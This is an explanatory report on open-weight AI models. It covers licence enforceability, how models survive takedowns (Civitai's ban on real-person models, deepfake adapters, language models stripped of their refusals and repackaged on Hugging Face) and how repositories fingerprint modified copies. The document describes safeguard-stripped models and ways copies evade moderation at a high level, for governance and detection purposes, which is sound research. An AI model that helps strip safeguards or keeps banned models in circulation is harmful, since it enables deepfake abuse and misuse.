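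Suppose a developer publishes a language model under a licence that prohibits using it to give medical advice, as some OpenRAIL licences do. A student clicks "I accept" on the official page, downloads the model and uploads a copy to her own Hugging Face page without the licence. A hobbyist downloads her copy, trains it on medical texts and uploads the result to his own page. He also sends it directly to a start-up, which uses it in an app that answers patients' questions.

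| Holder | Has agreed to | Who could act | What the developer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Hugging Face's terms and the developer's licence | Hugging Face, or the developer for breach of contract | She accepted the licence and broke it |
| Hobbyist | Hugging Face's terms | Hugging Face, or the developer if it has copyright | Copyright covers the weights, and he copied them |
| Start-up | Nothing | The developer, if it has copyright | Copyright covers the weights, and the start-up's model descends from them |

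The developer has the simplest case against the student. American courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, and her click is good evidence that she did. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that the official repositories for Meta's Llama models and Stability AI's image models required such a click, and that people regularly re-uploaded models with the licence altered or missing. But the student gave no medical advice, and a court might award the developer very little for a missing licence file.

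The hobbyist and the start-up have promised the developer nothing, and a contract generally binds only the people who made it. Open-source software licences rely on the wider reach of copyright, which lets an owner sue anyone who copies a work without permission, including people who never saw the licence.

The developer would also have to show where the start-up's model came from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that checking compliance with a base model's licence means verifying every generation of models derived from it. The developer may never suspect anything, because the start-up runs the model on its own servers and patients see only the answers.

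### Whether anyone owns the weights

American copyright protects only works with a human author. A developer's staff choose the data and the training method, but a program then sets the billions of numbers that make up the model's weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this to typing a request into an image generator, which the US Copyright Office generally does not count as authorship of the picture. Copyright also excludes purely functional things such as methods of operation, and weights are essentially a formula for turning an input into an output. Henderson and Lemley conclude that copyright probably does not cover weights in most cases.

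The best argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that somebody wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer could instead claim copyright in its collection of training data or in the software that runs the model. But developers generally don't own most of the data they train on, and users can easily switch to other software.

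A developer might also argue that its model has memorised text the developer owns. This would be awkward for an AI company, because authors who sue such companies make the same argument about their own work. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that a Munich court treated memorised works in a model's weights as copies, while the High Court in London held that weights contain only learned patterns. Those cases concerned other people's rights in the training material, not whether the developer owns the weights.

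Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, still found no settled precedent on that question. A licence is permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, so if the developer has no copyright or similar right, the hobbyist and the start-up don't need one.

EU law offers another possible basis, a special right that protects a substantial investment in a database even if the database involves no creativity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, by Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), argues that weights could qualify, including those of a fine-tuned model. The United States has no equivalent, and the EU normally grants the right only to makers based there, so it might help the French developer Mistral but not Meta or Moonshot.

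A Chinese court has protected a model without relying on copyright. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into cartoon characters. Seven weeks later a competitor added a similar effect to its B612 app. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models' structure and parameters nearly identical, and the competitor could not show that it had developed its own. In March 2025 the court ruled for Douyin under unfair competition law, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025).

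China's Supreme People's Court later published the case as an example for other courts (China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025)). The ruling should help a developer whose business rival takes its model, but it would be much less useful against someone who makes fake nudes at home and doesn't compete with the developer. A developer that had invited the public to download its weights might also struggle to show that using them was unfair.

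### Which promises a court would enforce

Even if copyright covers weights, breaking a licence is not always infringement. American courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and covenants, which are promises about other behaviour. An owner can sue for infringement over a broken condition, but only for breach of contract over a broken covenant. A duty to include the licence with every copy looks like a condition, while a ban on medical advice looks more like a covenant because it concerns what people do with the model's answers. To enforce that ban, the developer might therefore need the start-up to have agreed to the licence.

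In the United States, federal copyright law also overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about when this rule blocks contract claims. In 1996 an appeals court enforced a software licence, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court ruled that it couldn't use a contract to control copying.

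Henderson and Lemley expect courts to reject many contractual limits on copying, along with bans on using a model to train competing models. They think courts might enforce some narrow terms on responsible use. The rules that matter most for safety may therefore be the easiest to defend as contracts, but contracts don't bind people who never agreed to them.

Some developers try to bind later users by making each user pass the terms on. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who shares Gemma or a modified version to give recipients a copy of the agreement. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports a critic's argument that, under similar clauses in responsible AI licences, the person who shares the model has no duty to enforce the terms against the next user, and the developer can't sue that user. If one person leaves out the agreement, later users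 also get no notice of it.

Other licences restrict use in certain countries or by certain companies. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan3D-2, the model with the EU download block, excludes the European Union, Britain and South Korea. A European who gets the file from another source has no permission to use it, but that matters only if Tencent has a right to withhold permission. Meta's Llama licences require companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask for separate permission. That clause is easier to apply because very few companies are that large and Meta knows who they are.

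### What happens to licences in practice

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the declared licences of models on Hugging Face with those of their fine-tuned versions. About 15% of the 320,065 pairs had different licences, and most changes were to less restrictive terms. When a version of Gemma changed licence, it most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard open-source licences without Gemma's restrictions on use. Some changes may have been lawful, for instance if the original model's developer had agreed to them. The comparison also omits models whose uploaders hid what they were based on.

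Restrictions seem to disappear more often when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models. They searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models, and checked the code for commands that load a model to exclude programs that merely mentioned one. They then compared the licences of the remaining projects, about 136,000, with those of the models.

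One study found a licence conflict in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project. In about 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with restrictions on use, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from models with such licences led to a project with the same type of licence.

These figures probably overstate how often people break the rules. A project's licence normally covers its own code, and a program that loads a model by its Hugging Face name usually downloads the weights from there. The program's author may never have redistributed the model or used it for anything the licence forbids. The result also depends heavily on which licences count as compatible. Jewitt and colleagues counted a conflict when an application dropped the terms of a machine-learning licence. The conflict rate was 3.2% under the EU's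 compatibility table, which was designed for conventional licences, and 1.1% under the table from an earlier study. The study is better evidence that an application's users may never see the model's restrictions than that a third of developers are breaking the law.

Developers also neglect much simpler duties. Permissive licences let people use a model for almost anything but require them to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with such a licence lacked its full text. Among applications that used models with both the text and the notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Including a text file takes almost no effort, so many of these developers were probably careless or unaware of the rule. Developers who neglect this duty seem unlikely to pass on a page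 of restrictions.

### A proposal for keeping later users informed

Chae and colleagues examined the model cards, or project descriptions, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a licence for 85% of the models but an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, for only 21.2%. Alibaba has published such a policy for its Qwen models, but neither their cards nor their licences mention it. Most Qwen models have an Apache licence, which grants broad rights without restricting use. Someone who broke the policy could cite that licence as evidence that Alibaba had allowed what they did.

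Chae and colleagues propose three linked documents. A "safety card" would list the models a new model descends from, including any whose answers its developer used as training data. It would describe how the developer trained the model to refuse requests, how the model behaved in realistic misuse tests and when its safeguards failed. A standard use policy would replace the different policies developers write now. A revised Apache licence would include that policy and cover other legal rights as well as copyright.

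Putting the policy inside the licence would remove the contradiction in Qwen's terms, but it would not give a developer copyright it doesn't have. A developer that broadly restricts use might also lose the EU's exemption for free open-source models.

Chae and colleagues also want repositories to make users acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading the model, which may be the more useful idea. If Hugging Face had also required users to accept the licence, including for re-uploads that named their parent model, the hobbyist in the earlier example might have had to agree to the ban on medical advice. The student could still have avoided this requirement by hiding where her copy came from, and it would not have applied to the start-up, which received its file directly. Chae and colleagues suggest digitally signed cards and software that automatically passes a model's records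 on to modified versions as later work. Nobody has yet measured whether any of these measures would reduce misuse.

### Companies with something to lose

According to cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name. This includes products built on modified versions of the model. The programming tool Cursor did not display the name when it launched its Kimi-based Composer 2 model in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reported that Cursor's revenue was above the threshold and that Moonshot initially raised concerns about the licence.

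In a statement reproduced by Willison, Moonshot then said that Cursor was using the model through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. The dispute therefore never tested the clause in court. Still, Moonshot knew whom to contact, and a company like Cursor has much more to lose than an anonymous uploader, because its customers and investors may ask about its licences and it could lose a product if a court ruled against it.

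Meta had more trouble with anonymous holders of its leaked LLaMA model. In 2023 it sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial repositories hosting it, but gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, even with clear evidence of misuse. They advise developers not to rely much on such terms, and want legislators to decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

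A lawsuit against a company that admitted copying a model's weights but had never accepted the licence could settle whether copyright or a similar right protects the weights. A case against someone who had clicked "I accept" and then broken a ban on a particular use would show whether such a promise is enforceable as a contract.

Researchers could study compliance without waiting for a court ruling. They could search for applications that openly offer a use their model's licence forbids, and compare how often registered companies and anonymous developers do this. They could also notify a random half of the projects with missing licence terms and see how many restore them. If most did, reminders from repositories might achieve more than lawsuits.

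## Whether removed models stay available

People who have downloaded a model can post it again after a takedown, regardless of its licence. One of the best-documented cases came after Civitai removed its models of real people in 2025.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai had first tried a narrower ban, in August 2024, on bounties (paid requests to other users) for depictions of real people. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and found that 323 asked for deepfakes of real people, about nine in ten of them women. Such requests continued after the ban, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper. Most bounties of all kinds asked for an adapter instead of a finished picture, so one request could produce a tool that many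 people could reuse.

Payment processors forced a much bigger change. On 23 April 2025, Civitai banned depictions of self-harm and several kinds of sexual content. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped users earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor. In May, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai had lost the processor and would pause card payments from 23 May.

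On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. The ban in its *Policy Update* (2025) covered even innocent pictures and fan art of a film character with a recognisable actor's face. Civitai said it had to finish the removals within the week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a new American law against nonconsensual intimate images.

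Under the notice, uploaders would keep access to their own files for "a short period of time" before deletion. The notice set no download deadline for anyone else, but the April changes had already given users reason to think more restrictions might follow. Volunteers began organising an archive in early May. By 27 May, more than 100 people had joined their chat server, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025).

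Civitai seems to have cut off access to many models sooner than the volunteers expected. One of them said "many thousands" could no longer be backed up. In a separate group for people who made fake pornography, some users urged each other to save models of real people, while others complained that the files were already gone.

A fast takedown can therefore prevent some copying, at least when there are too many files for volunteers to save in time. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 within hours, but people had already copied it. They had only one release to save, while Civitai's volunteers had tens of thousands.

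In July 2025, about two months after Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Its reporter worked from a list of deleted models compiled by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich. According to their data, Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so up to one in ten had a known copy on Hugging Face.

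The share that survived anywhere is probably much higher. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, point out that adapters released before the ban may remain on users' computers, in private channels and on other platforms. Hawkins and colleagues published figures around the time of the ban that imply an average of more than 400 downloads per deepfake model. Popular models account for many of those downloads, but even an obscure one may still be on somebody's disk. A private copy doesn't help someone else looking for the model unless its owner posts it.

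### How long the copies stayed on Hugging Face

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's repeated requests for comment. More than a week after the article appeared, Transformer found the models still online. It sent Hugging Face links to the ones it had reviewed, and by 24 July the company had removed some. Several others were still accessible, including a video model based on an actress's appearance in a film released when she was 15. A few users had uploaded much of the celebrity material, and Hugging Face had not banned the prolific uploaders whose accounts Transformer checked.

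Transformer looked again in June 2026 and reported in *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* that most of those users still seemed to have accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. The site still had many similar models. One user offered more than a dozen for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress.

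*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite multiple requests to remove them. The paper credits 404 Media, but the figure matches Transformer's report on a single model that had been online for almost five months when the reporter found it. That model must have been uploaded before Civitai's ban. Its age shows how long Hugging Face can fail to notice a serious violation, but not how long the company takes to act on a report.

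Part of the delay may come from the difference between the two sites' rules. 404 Media noted that Hugging Face banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly ban models of real people. The deleted Civitai models included two of Vladimir Putin, which somebody might want for satire. Many of the copies had names so generic that a moderator could not tell from the page whom they depicted. Hugging Face therefore had to decide about each model itself, even with a list of everything Civitai had deleted. These difficulties do little to excuse the delay for models whose file names openly described pornography of a named celebrity.

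These reports show that thousands of copies stayed available for weeks, and some for much longer. Neither publication counted how many of the original 5,000 copies Hugging Face eventually removed, so nobody can calculate a typical removal time from the reports.

### A count across eight repositories

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked for copies on a larger scale. They searched Civitai, Hugging Face, five other repositories and an archive site for image models whose makers advertised them for prohibited uses. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 such models.

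To decide what counted as prohibited, the researchers combined the rules of the seven repositories that had published any; the archive site had none. A model qualified if at least one repository banned or restricted its advertised use, even if its host did not. For example, models for sexualised poses and props, the largest subcategory, counted although only three of the seven repositories restricted them. The total is therefore not a count of illegal models or of models that broke their host's rules. About 76% of the models were for sexual or nude images and 38% were for copying protected characters or other intellectual property, with some models in both groups. Only 935 were for making pictures of real people.

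Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords and collected 42,906 candidate models. They then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to check each one's name, description and sample pictures. It first picked out 28,948 text-to-image models, and then the ones among them that advertised a prohibited use.

Two people checked a random sample of 500 models at each stage. In the first sample, GPT-5 made no false identifications but missed about 10% of the text-to-image models. In the second, about 12% of its prohibited-use labels were wrong, and it missed about 6% of the labels it should have applied. It sometimes mistook a warning against misuse for an advertisement. For example, it labelled one model as a tool for political misinformation when the model's description discouraged political manipulation.

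These error rates are low enough for a rough count, but they apply only to models that the keyword search found. That search found 621 qualifying models on Hugging Face. But 2,099 entries on the archive site linked to files on Hugging Face, so the search must have missed most of the archived models stored there. This fits 404 Media's finding that copies often had uninformative names. Wang and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound.

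The total also counts entries rather than distinct models, so two versions of an adapter count as four if another site copied both. This matters for the study's two most striking percentages, which have different denominators.

| What the study counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive entries already removed from Civitai | 997 | 8,318 entries on the archive site | 11.99% |
| The same entries | 997 | 23,947 entries on all eight sites | 4.2% |
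| Entries labelled as copies | 9,760 | 23,947 entries on all eight sites | 40.76% |
| Entries labelled as copies, without the archive site | 1,442 | 15,629 entries on the other seven | 9.2% |

The 997 models had disappeared from Civitai, but people could still reach them through the archive site. They made up about 12% of that site's entries and about 4% of all the entries in the study.

The 40.76% figure is high mainly because it includes the whole archive site, where every entry is a copy by definition. On the other seven repositories, 9.2% of entries were labeled as coming from elsewhere. Some repositories copy popular models from competitors to enlarge their own collections, so many of these copies had nothing to do with a ban. This figure also excludes copies that ordinary users upload without naming the source, so the real share could be well above 9.2%.

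These percentages don't show what share of removed models survived, because Wang and colleagues started with the models they could find and had no count of those that had vanished everywhere. If Civitai had removed 1,000 qualifying models in total, 997 survivors would mean that its takedowns had almost no effect on availability, but if it had removed 20,000, only about 5% would still be reachable through the archive. Uploaders may also have deleted some of the 997 models themselves, without any ban.

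### The surge of 24 April

The study's dates give better evidence that users react to new rules. The archive site accounted for 61.87% of all entries created on the eight sites in April 2025. Nearly four-fifths of those, or almost half of the month's total, appeared on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

People copied old models from Civitai to a second site, which Wang and colleagues call a mass migration, but developers mostly kept publishing new models on Civitai. It gained 451 new qualifying models in April and 446 in May.

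The timing strongly suggests that the surge was a response to the new rules, though an archive can also import thousands of entries at once for technical reasons. The surge came four weeks before Civitai banned models of real people. A repository that tightens its rules in stages may give archivists time to prepare for the stricter rules.

Much of the archive site is an index that describes and links to files stored elsewhere. For 5,680 of its entries, at least one download link led back to Civitai, and those links are useless once Civitai deletes the file. The links to Hugging Face led to 3,820 different files on 942 project pages, uploaded by 424 accounts. About 80% of those pages had no description or an empty one. Only about 12% had Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label.

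So an "archived" model can still depend on a large company that has a content policy and can delete it. Hugging Face could remove those 3,820 files without the archive's cooperation. Some would survive elsewhere, since the average archive entry named almost two source sites, but the index might then contain many dead links.

Models can also outlast their original pages without being archived, because developers often publish the same model on several sites from the beginning. In the study, 2,093 entries included a link to the model on another repository. Two companies that run image models for other businesses also offered 3,930 of the entries as hosted services. If such a company keeps a model after its original page disappears, customers can keep using it without finding the file.

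### Counting copies of stripped models

A different group of users copies language models that someone has modified to remove their refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 originals of these modified models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies per original on average.

10a Labs, a company that studies AI misuse, searched for terms that uploaders use for such models in English, Chinese and Japanese. It also collected everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. This produced 17,727 candidate project pages, which GPT-5 sorted into originals, repackaged copies, merges, datasets and irrelevant results. It discarded about 30% as irrelevant.

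Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. Wang and colleagues' test of GPT-5 can't be used to estimate that rate, because it involved a different task and different models. The number of copies would be too high if GPT-5 mistook many ordinary compressed models for stripped ones, and too low if the search missed pages with unusual names. The figures show that repackaging is common, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 2.4 from, say, 1.8.

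The number of copies per original also varies widely around the average. One producer's 192 originals had roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average is fewer than two copies per original. Other people made 73 repackaged versions of another stripped model, which a company had commissioned for its own service. Many originals probably have no copies.

Most people who publish copies of these models don't do the stripping themselves. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that published originals and 1,011 that published repackaged copies, and only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published repackaged copies. The repackagers copy whatever is public, and some accept requests from users. Many producers may not know about these copies.

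10a Labs concludes that stripped models "persist regardless of upstream removal", meaning removal of the original. This is plausible, but its data are counts of copies and don't show what happened after takedowns. A model with three copies today may have none next month if Hugging Face removes them all.

One of the busiest repackaging accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face together with its models after the data collection ended. 10a Labs writes that these models persist as copies elsewhere, but it did not track them. It could have searched for each of the 936 models and reported how many were still available from another account. It also doesn't say whether Hugging Face closed the account or the owner left.

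More recent reporting gives no sign of a general purge. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped in July 2026. This number is smaller than 10a Labs' total, but it depends on uploaders' tags, so it isn't evidence of a decline. In early October, Hugging Face took down a stripped model that its maker openly advertised for cyberattacks. Similar models by the same person remained online in November, one of them behind a page where users had to accept conditions.

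Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one and kept the others. Its policy prohibits models designed to produce malicious code or break into systems, and a stripped model may not have been designed for either purpose. Many of the copies that 10a Labs counted may therefore have survived because nobody tried to remove them, so their survival is not evidence that takedowns fail.

### Why a few copies can be enough

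The more copies of a model there are, the more likely it is that at least one survives a takedown. Suppose moderators have a 90% chance of finding and removing each copy, and finding one doesn't change their chance of finding another. With three copies, the chance of removing them all is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so at least one survives about 27% of the time. With ten copies, at least one survives about 65% of the time.

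In practice, finding one copy often helps moderators find the rest. If a repository compares every file with a list of banned files, it may recognise all the copies of a model or none of them. The last column of the table shows this extreme case, in which the system has a 90% chance of catching every copy.

| Copies online | Each copy has a 90% chance of removal | Each copy has a 99% chance of removal | 90% chance of removing all copies together |
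|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 10% |

*Chance that at least one copy survives.*

Shared detection makes extra copies much less useful to archivists, even when it removes no more files on average. Moderators delete nine in ten copies in both of the 90% columns. With separate searches, the surviving copies are scattered across many models, so many models remain available. If detection is shared, most models disappear completely and a few keep all their copies. When a repository reports only that it removed 90% of banned files, readers can't tell which of these happened.

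Real cases fall in between. Identical files on Hugging Face may well be detected together because one company can search for all of them. Copies on repositories in different countries are closer to the independent case unless the companies exchange information. Wang and colleagues recommend that repositories share identifiers of banned models and tell each other about removals. This would help only if the other repositories could recognise a copy and agreed that it should be removed. If one site with a copy refuses to remove anything, the model is certain to stay available, however well the others cooperate.

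The table describes only one round of removals, so it leaves out re-uploading, which makes the numbers worse over time. Suppose moderators delete every public copy of a model, but each month there is a 20% chance that somebody posts it again from a private disk. The chance that it reappears within a year is about 93%.

A repository can still limit how long each new copy stays up. If a banned model returns an average of 150 days after each takedown, and moderators take another 150 days to notice the new copy, the model is online half the time. If they take ten days, it is online about 6% of the time. Hugging Face's slow response in 2025 therefore matters even if its takedowns could never be permanent.

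People can also replace a deleted stripped model by starting again from the ordinary release, which usually remains online. Automated software released in late 2025 made this much easier. 10a Labs estimates that producers published about 89 new stripped models a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. If every copy of one stripped model were deleted, a user might still find another version of the same original within a few minutes.

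An adapter for a particular person's face can also be replaced, but somebody has to collect pictures of that person and train a new one. Strangers will readily do this for a film star but are much less likely to do it for someone who isn't famous. A takedown may therefore protect the less famous person better, provided the original maker doesn't post the adapter again.

### What happens if the busiest accounts disappear

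Three accounts published about 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted (2,905, 936 and 364 copies). Hugging Face could remove more than half of the copies by acting against those accounts. Pursuing the people who make the originals would take far longer, because 61% of them had published only one stripped model.

Closing those three accounts would halve the number of copies, but 3,959 would remain, or about 1.1 for each original, and the originals would still be online. A typical model might go from three public files (the original and two copies) to two. If moderators then had a 90% chance of removing each file, the chance that at least one survived would fall from 27% to 19%.

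Deleting the accounts would considerably shrink the selection of stripped models, but many of the best-known ones would stay available. A popular model with dozens of copies from different accounts could lose half of them and still be easy to find. A model that only one busy account had repackaged might disappear in the format most people can use.

Other users could also take over the requests that the closed accounts used to handle, since more than 1,000 accounts already repackage these models. The replacements could be slower or less reliable, because the largest account belongs to a team that has partly automated its conversions. Nobody knows how quickly others would replace the lost output. The disappearance of an account with 936 copies would have been a natural case to study.

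Closing a busy account can also remove a lot of harmless material. One of the three accounts had published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted 364 as stripped copies. Deleting only those 364 would be more proportionate, although the owner's automated system might publish more stripped copies the next day.

A few hundred accounts stored the Civitai archive's files on Hugging Face, and many people needed the index to know what the files were. If the index disappeared, thousands of models might still exist but be almost impossible for a newcomer to find. But the archive's volunteers could keep a private copy of the index and publish it at another address. Wang and colleagues also found two project pages with the same 9,982 files, so deleting only one would have left all of those files available on Hugging Face.

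### Following models after a takedown

A better study would start with the models a repository is about to remove, instead of the copies researchers can still find later. Hugging Face or Civitai could give researchers a random sample of several thousand of these models, with the reason for each removal. The researchers would record which copies already existed, then search the main repositories and archives a day, a week, a month and a year after the takedown. Ghosh and colleagues want similar long-term research on Civitai, to find out whether its stricter policy changed users' behaviour or mainly its written rules.

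This would give a true survival rate, because the sample would include models that had vanished everywhere. The researchers could separate copies that existed before the takedown from those posted in response to it, and measure how long each new copy lasted and how many people downloaded it. If most removed models still had a popular copy a month later, takedowns by a single repository would do little to limit access. If copies existed but hardly anyone downloaded them, takedowns would be much more effective than the number of surviving files suggests.

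The sample should include several kinds of model, because a stripped language model is easier to replace than an adapter of a private person. It should also cover removals with and without notice. A repository that planned to delete a large group of models could randomly choose which removals to announce in advance. Comparing the two groups would show how much copying a notice period causes. Civitai's ban doesn't allow this comparison, because its users had been expecting changes for weeks.

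To measure the effect of closing busy accounts, Hugging Face could stagger its suspensions of those that break its rules. Researchers could then check whether, and how soon, other users replaced the missing copies. They would have to keep their list of surviving copies private, because publishing it would give people another way to find banned models.

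## Whether a repository can recognise a modified copy

A repository can keep a banned model off its site only if it notices when somebody uploads the model again. An identical copy is easy to recognise, but a copy that somebody has compressed or trained further is much harder. Many files that resemble a banned model are harmless.

### Exact matching

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a code of 64 letters and digits for a file of any size. Identical files always have the same hash, even if their names differ. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and two different files are so unlikely to share one that repositories can ignore the possibility. When somebody uploads a file, a repository can calculate its hash and check it against the hashes of banned files almost instantly.

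Hashes helped reveal how many of Civitai's deleted models had reached Hugging Face in 2025. 404 Media used a list from researchers that included each deleted model's name, old link and SHA-256 hash. With this data, the reporter could find copies through the volunteers' archive site even when the copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model".

Exact matching suits this case well because the volunteers had good reason to leave the files unchanged. They wanted to preserve the originals and let visitors search for them by hash. Hugging Face could have checked its own files against the same list without using the archive site.

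Civitai told Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, that when it removes a problematic model, it adds the model to an internal hash list and automatically blocks future uploads of the same file (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). Thorn did not check this. Users who report a model must provide evidence that the model itself produced the offending content, so some harmful models may never get onto the list.

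### What survives when the file changes

People change model files for ordinary reasons, and every change produces a new hash. Compression rounds the weights to save space, and converting a model to another format rearranges the file. Merging blends the weights of several models, and further training adjusts a model's weights. The 8,164 repackaged copies of stripped models that 10a Labs counted would therefore have different hashes from their originals. A repository could add each version to its list only after finding it.

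The weights in a modified copy often stay close to the original ones. Researchers commonly measure this with cosine similarity. A program lines up the two models' weights, multiplies each pair and adds the results. It then divides the total by a measure of the overall size of each set:

similarity(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

A score of 1 means the two sets have the same pattern, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common. Each model in this example has only four weights.

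| Model | Weights | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42, −0.19, 0.08, 0.31 | 1 |
| Compressed copy | 0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.999 |
| Unrelated model | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.05 |

Rounding changed every weight in the copy, but the similarity is still almost 1. The difference between a modified copy and an unrelated model can be even clearer in real models with billions of weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.998 between the language model Mistral-7B and a heavily compressed copy of it, and 0.003 between Mistral-7B and an unrelated model of the same shape.

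The tool, also called modelDNA, samples the same positions in each model, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file in about two minutes. It stores a summary of about 1.5 megabytes, called a fingerprint, which it can compare with those of other models. It combines cosine similarity with three other measures to estimate the probability that two models are related, and reports a match only if that probability is at least 90%.

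Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent model. These included fine-tuned models, models given much longer additional training and a descendant of several merges. The tool identified the right parent every time and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. But 107 comparisons are too few to establish a very low false-match rate. A tool that wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs would have about a 12% chance of making no false matches in a test of that size.

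Comparing weights works less well after extensive changes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares Meta's Llama 2 with models that Meta and others built from it. The similarity score was 0.998 after further training on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.93 after 13 billion and 0.53 after 500 billion. Few anonymous uploaders could afford that much training. The score was between 0.02 and 0.03 after developers removed large parts of the network. Comparing weights also can't detect distillation, because the new model learns from the old one's answers and doesn't inherit its weights.

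A weight comparison may also need to distinguish a copy from another model in the same product line. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested more than 110 pairs of language models. Older methods recognised models with a common parent, but were poor at distinguishing differently sized models in one developer's series from unrelated models. Their new method, which compares how the overall strength of the weights varies through the network, separated these groups much better.

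### Comparing behaviour

A program can also give two models the same inputs and compare their answers. If it has the files, it can also compare what happens inside the models. Tang and colleagues tested six methods on 56 language models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. They counted two models as related if their similarity was at least 0.5.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected |
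|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal responses to the same inputs | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Shifts in attention between paired inputs | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How each layer changes the internal response | 100% | 100% |

The two weight-based methods missed some related models but made no false matches. REEF labelled every pair as related, including the unrelated ones. Part of the problem is statistical. With 200 test inputs and 8,192 measurements for each, REEF's similarity measure gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976, which a correction reduced to 0.001.

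The correction didn't solve the problem for real models. Seven unrelated language models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other, probably because they had learned from similar text. A higher threshold would reduce the false matches, but one Qwen model resembled an unrelated model slightly more than it resembled its own fine-tuned version.

TrFP, which Tang and colleagues developed, made no mistakes. It tracks how the response changes through the model's layers. It measured an average similarity of 0.88 for compressed copies and 0.81 between merged models and their parents, both well above the threshold. Other researchers still need to test it on models from more families. It also has to run each model, which is slower and needs more powerful hardware than sampling a file.

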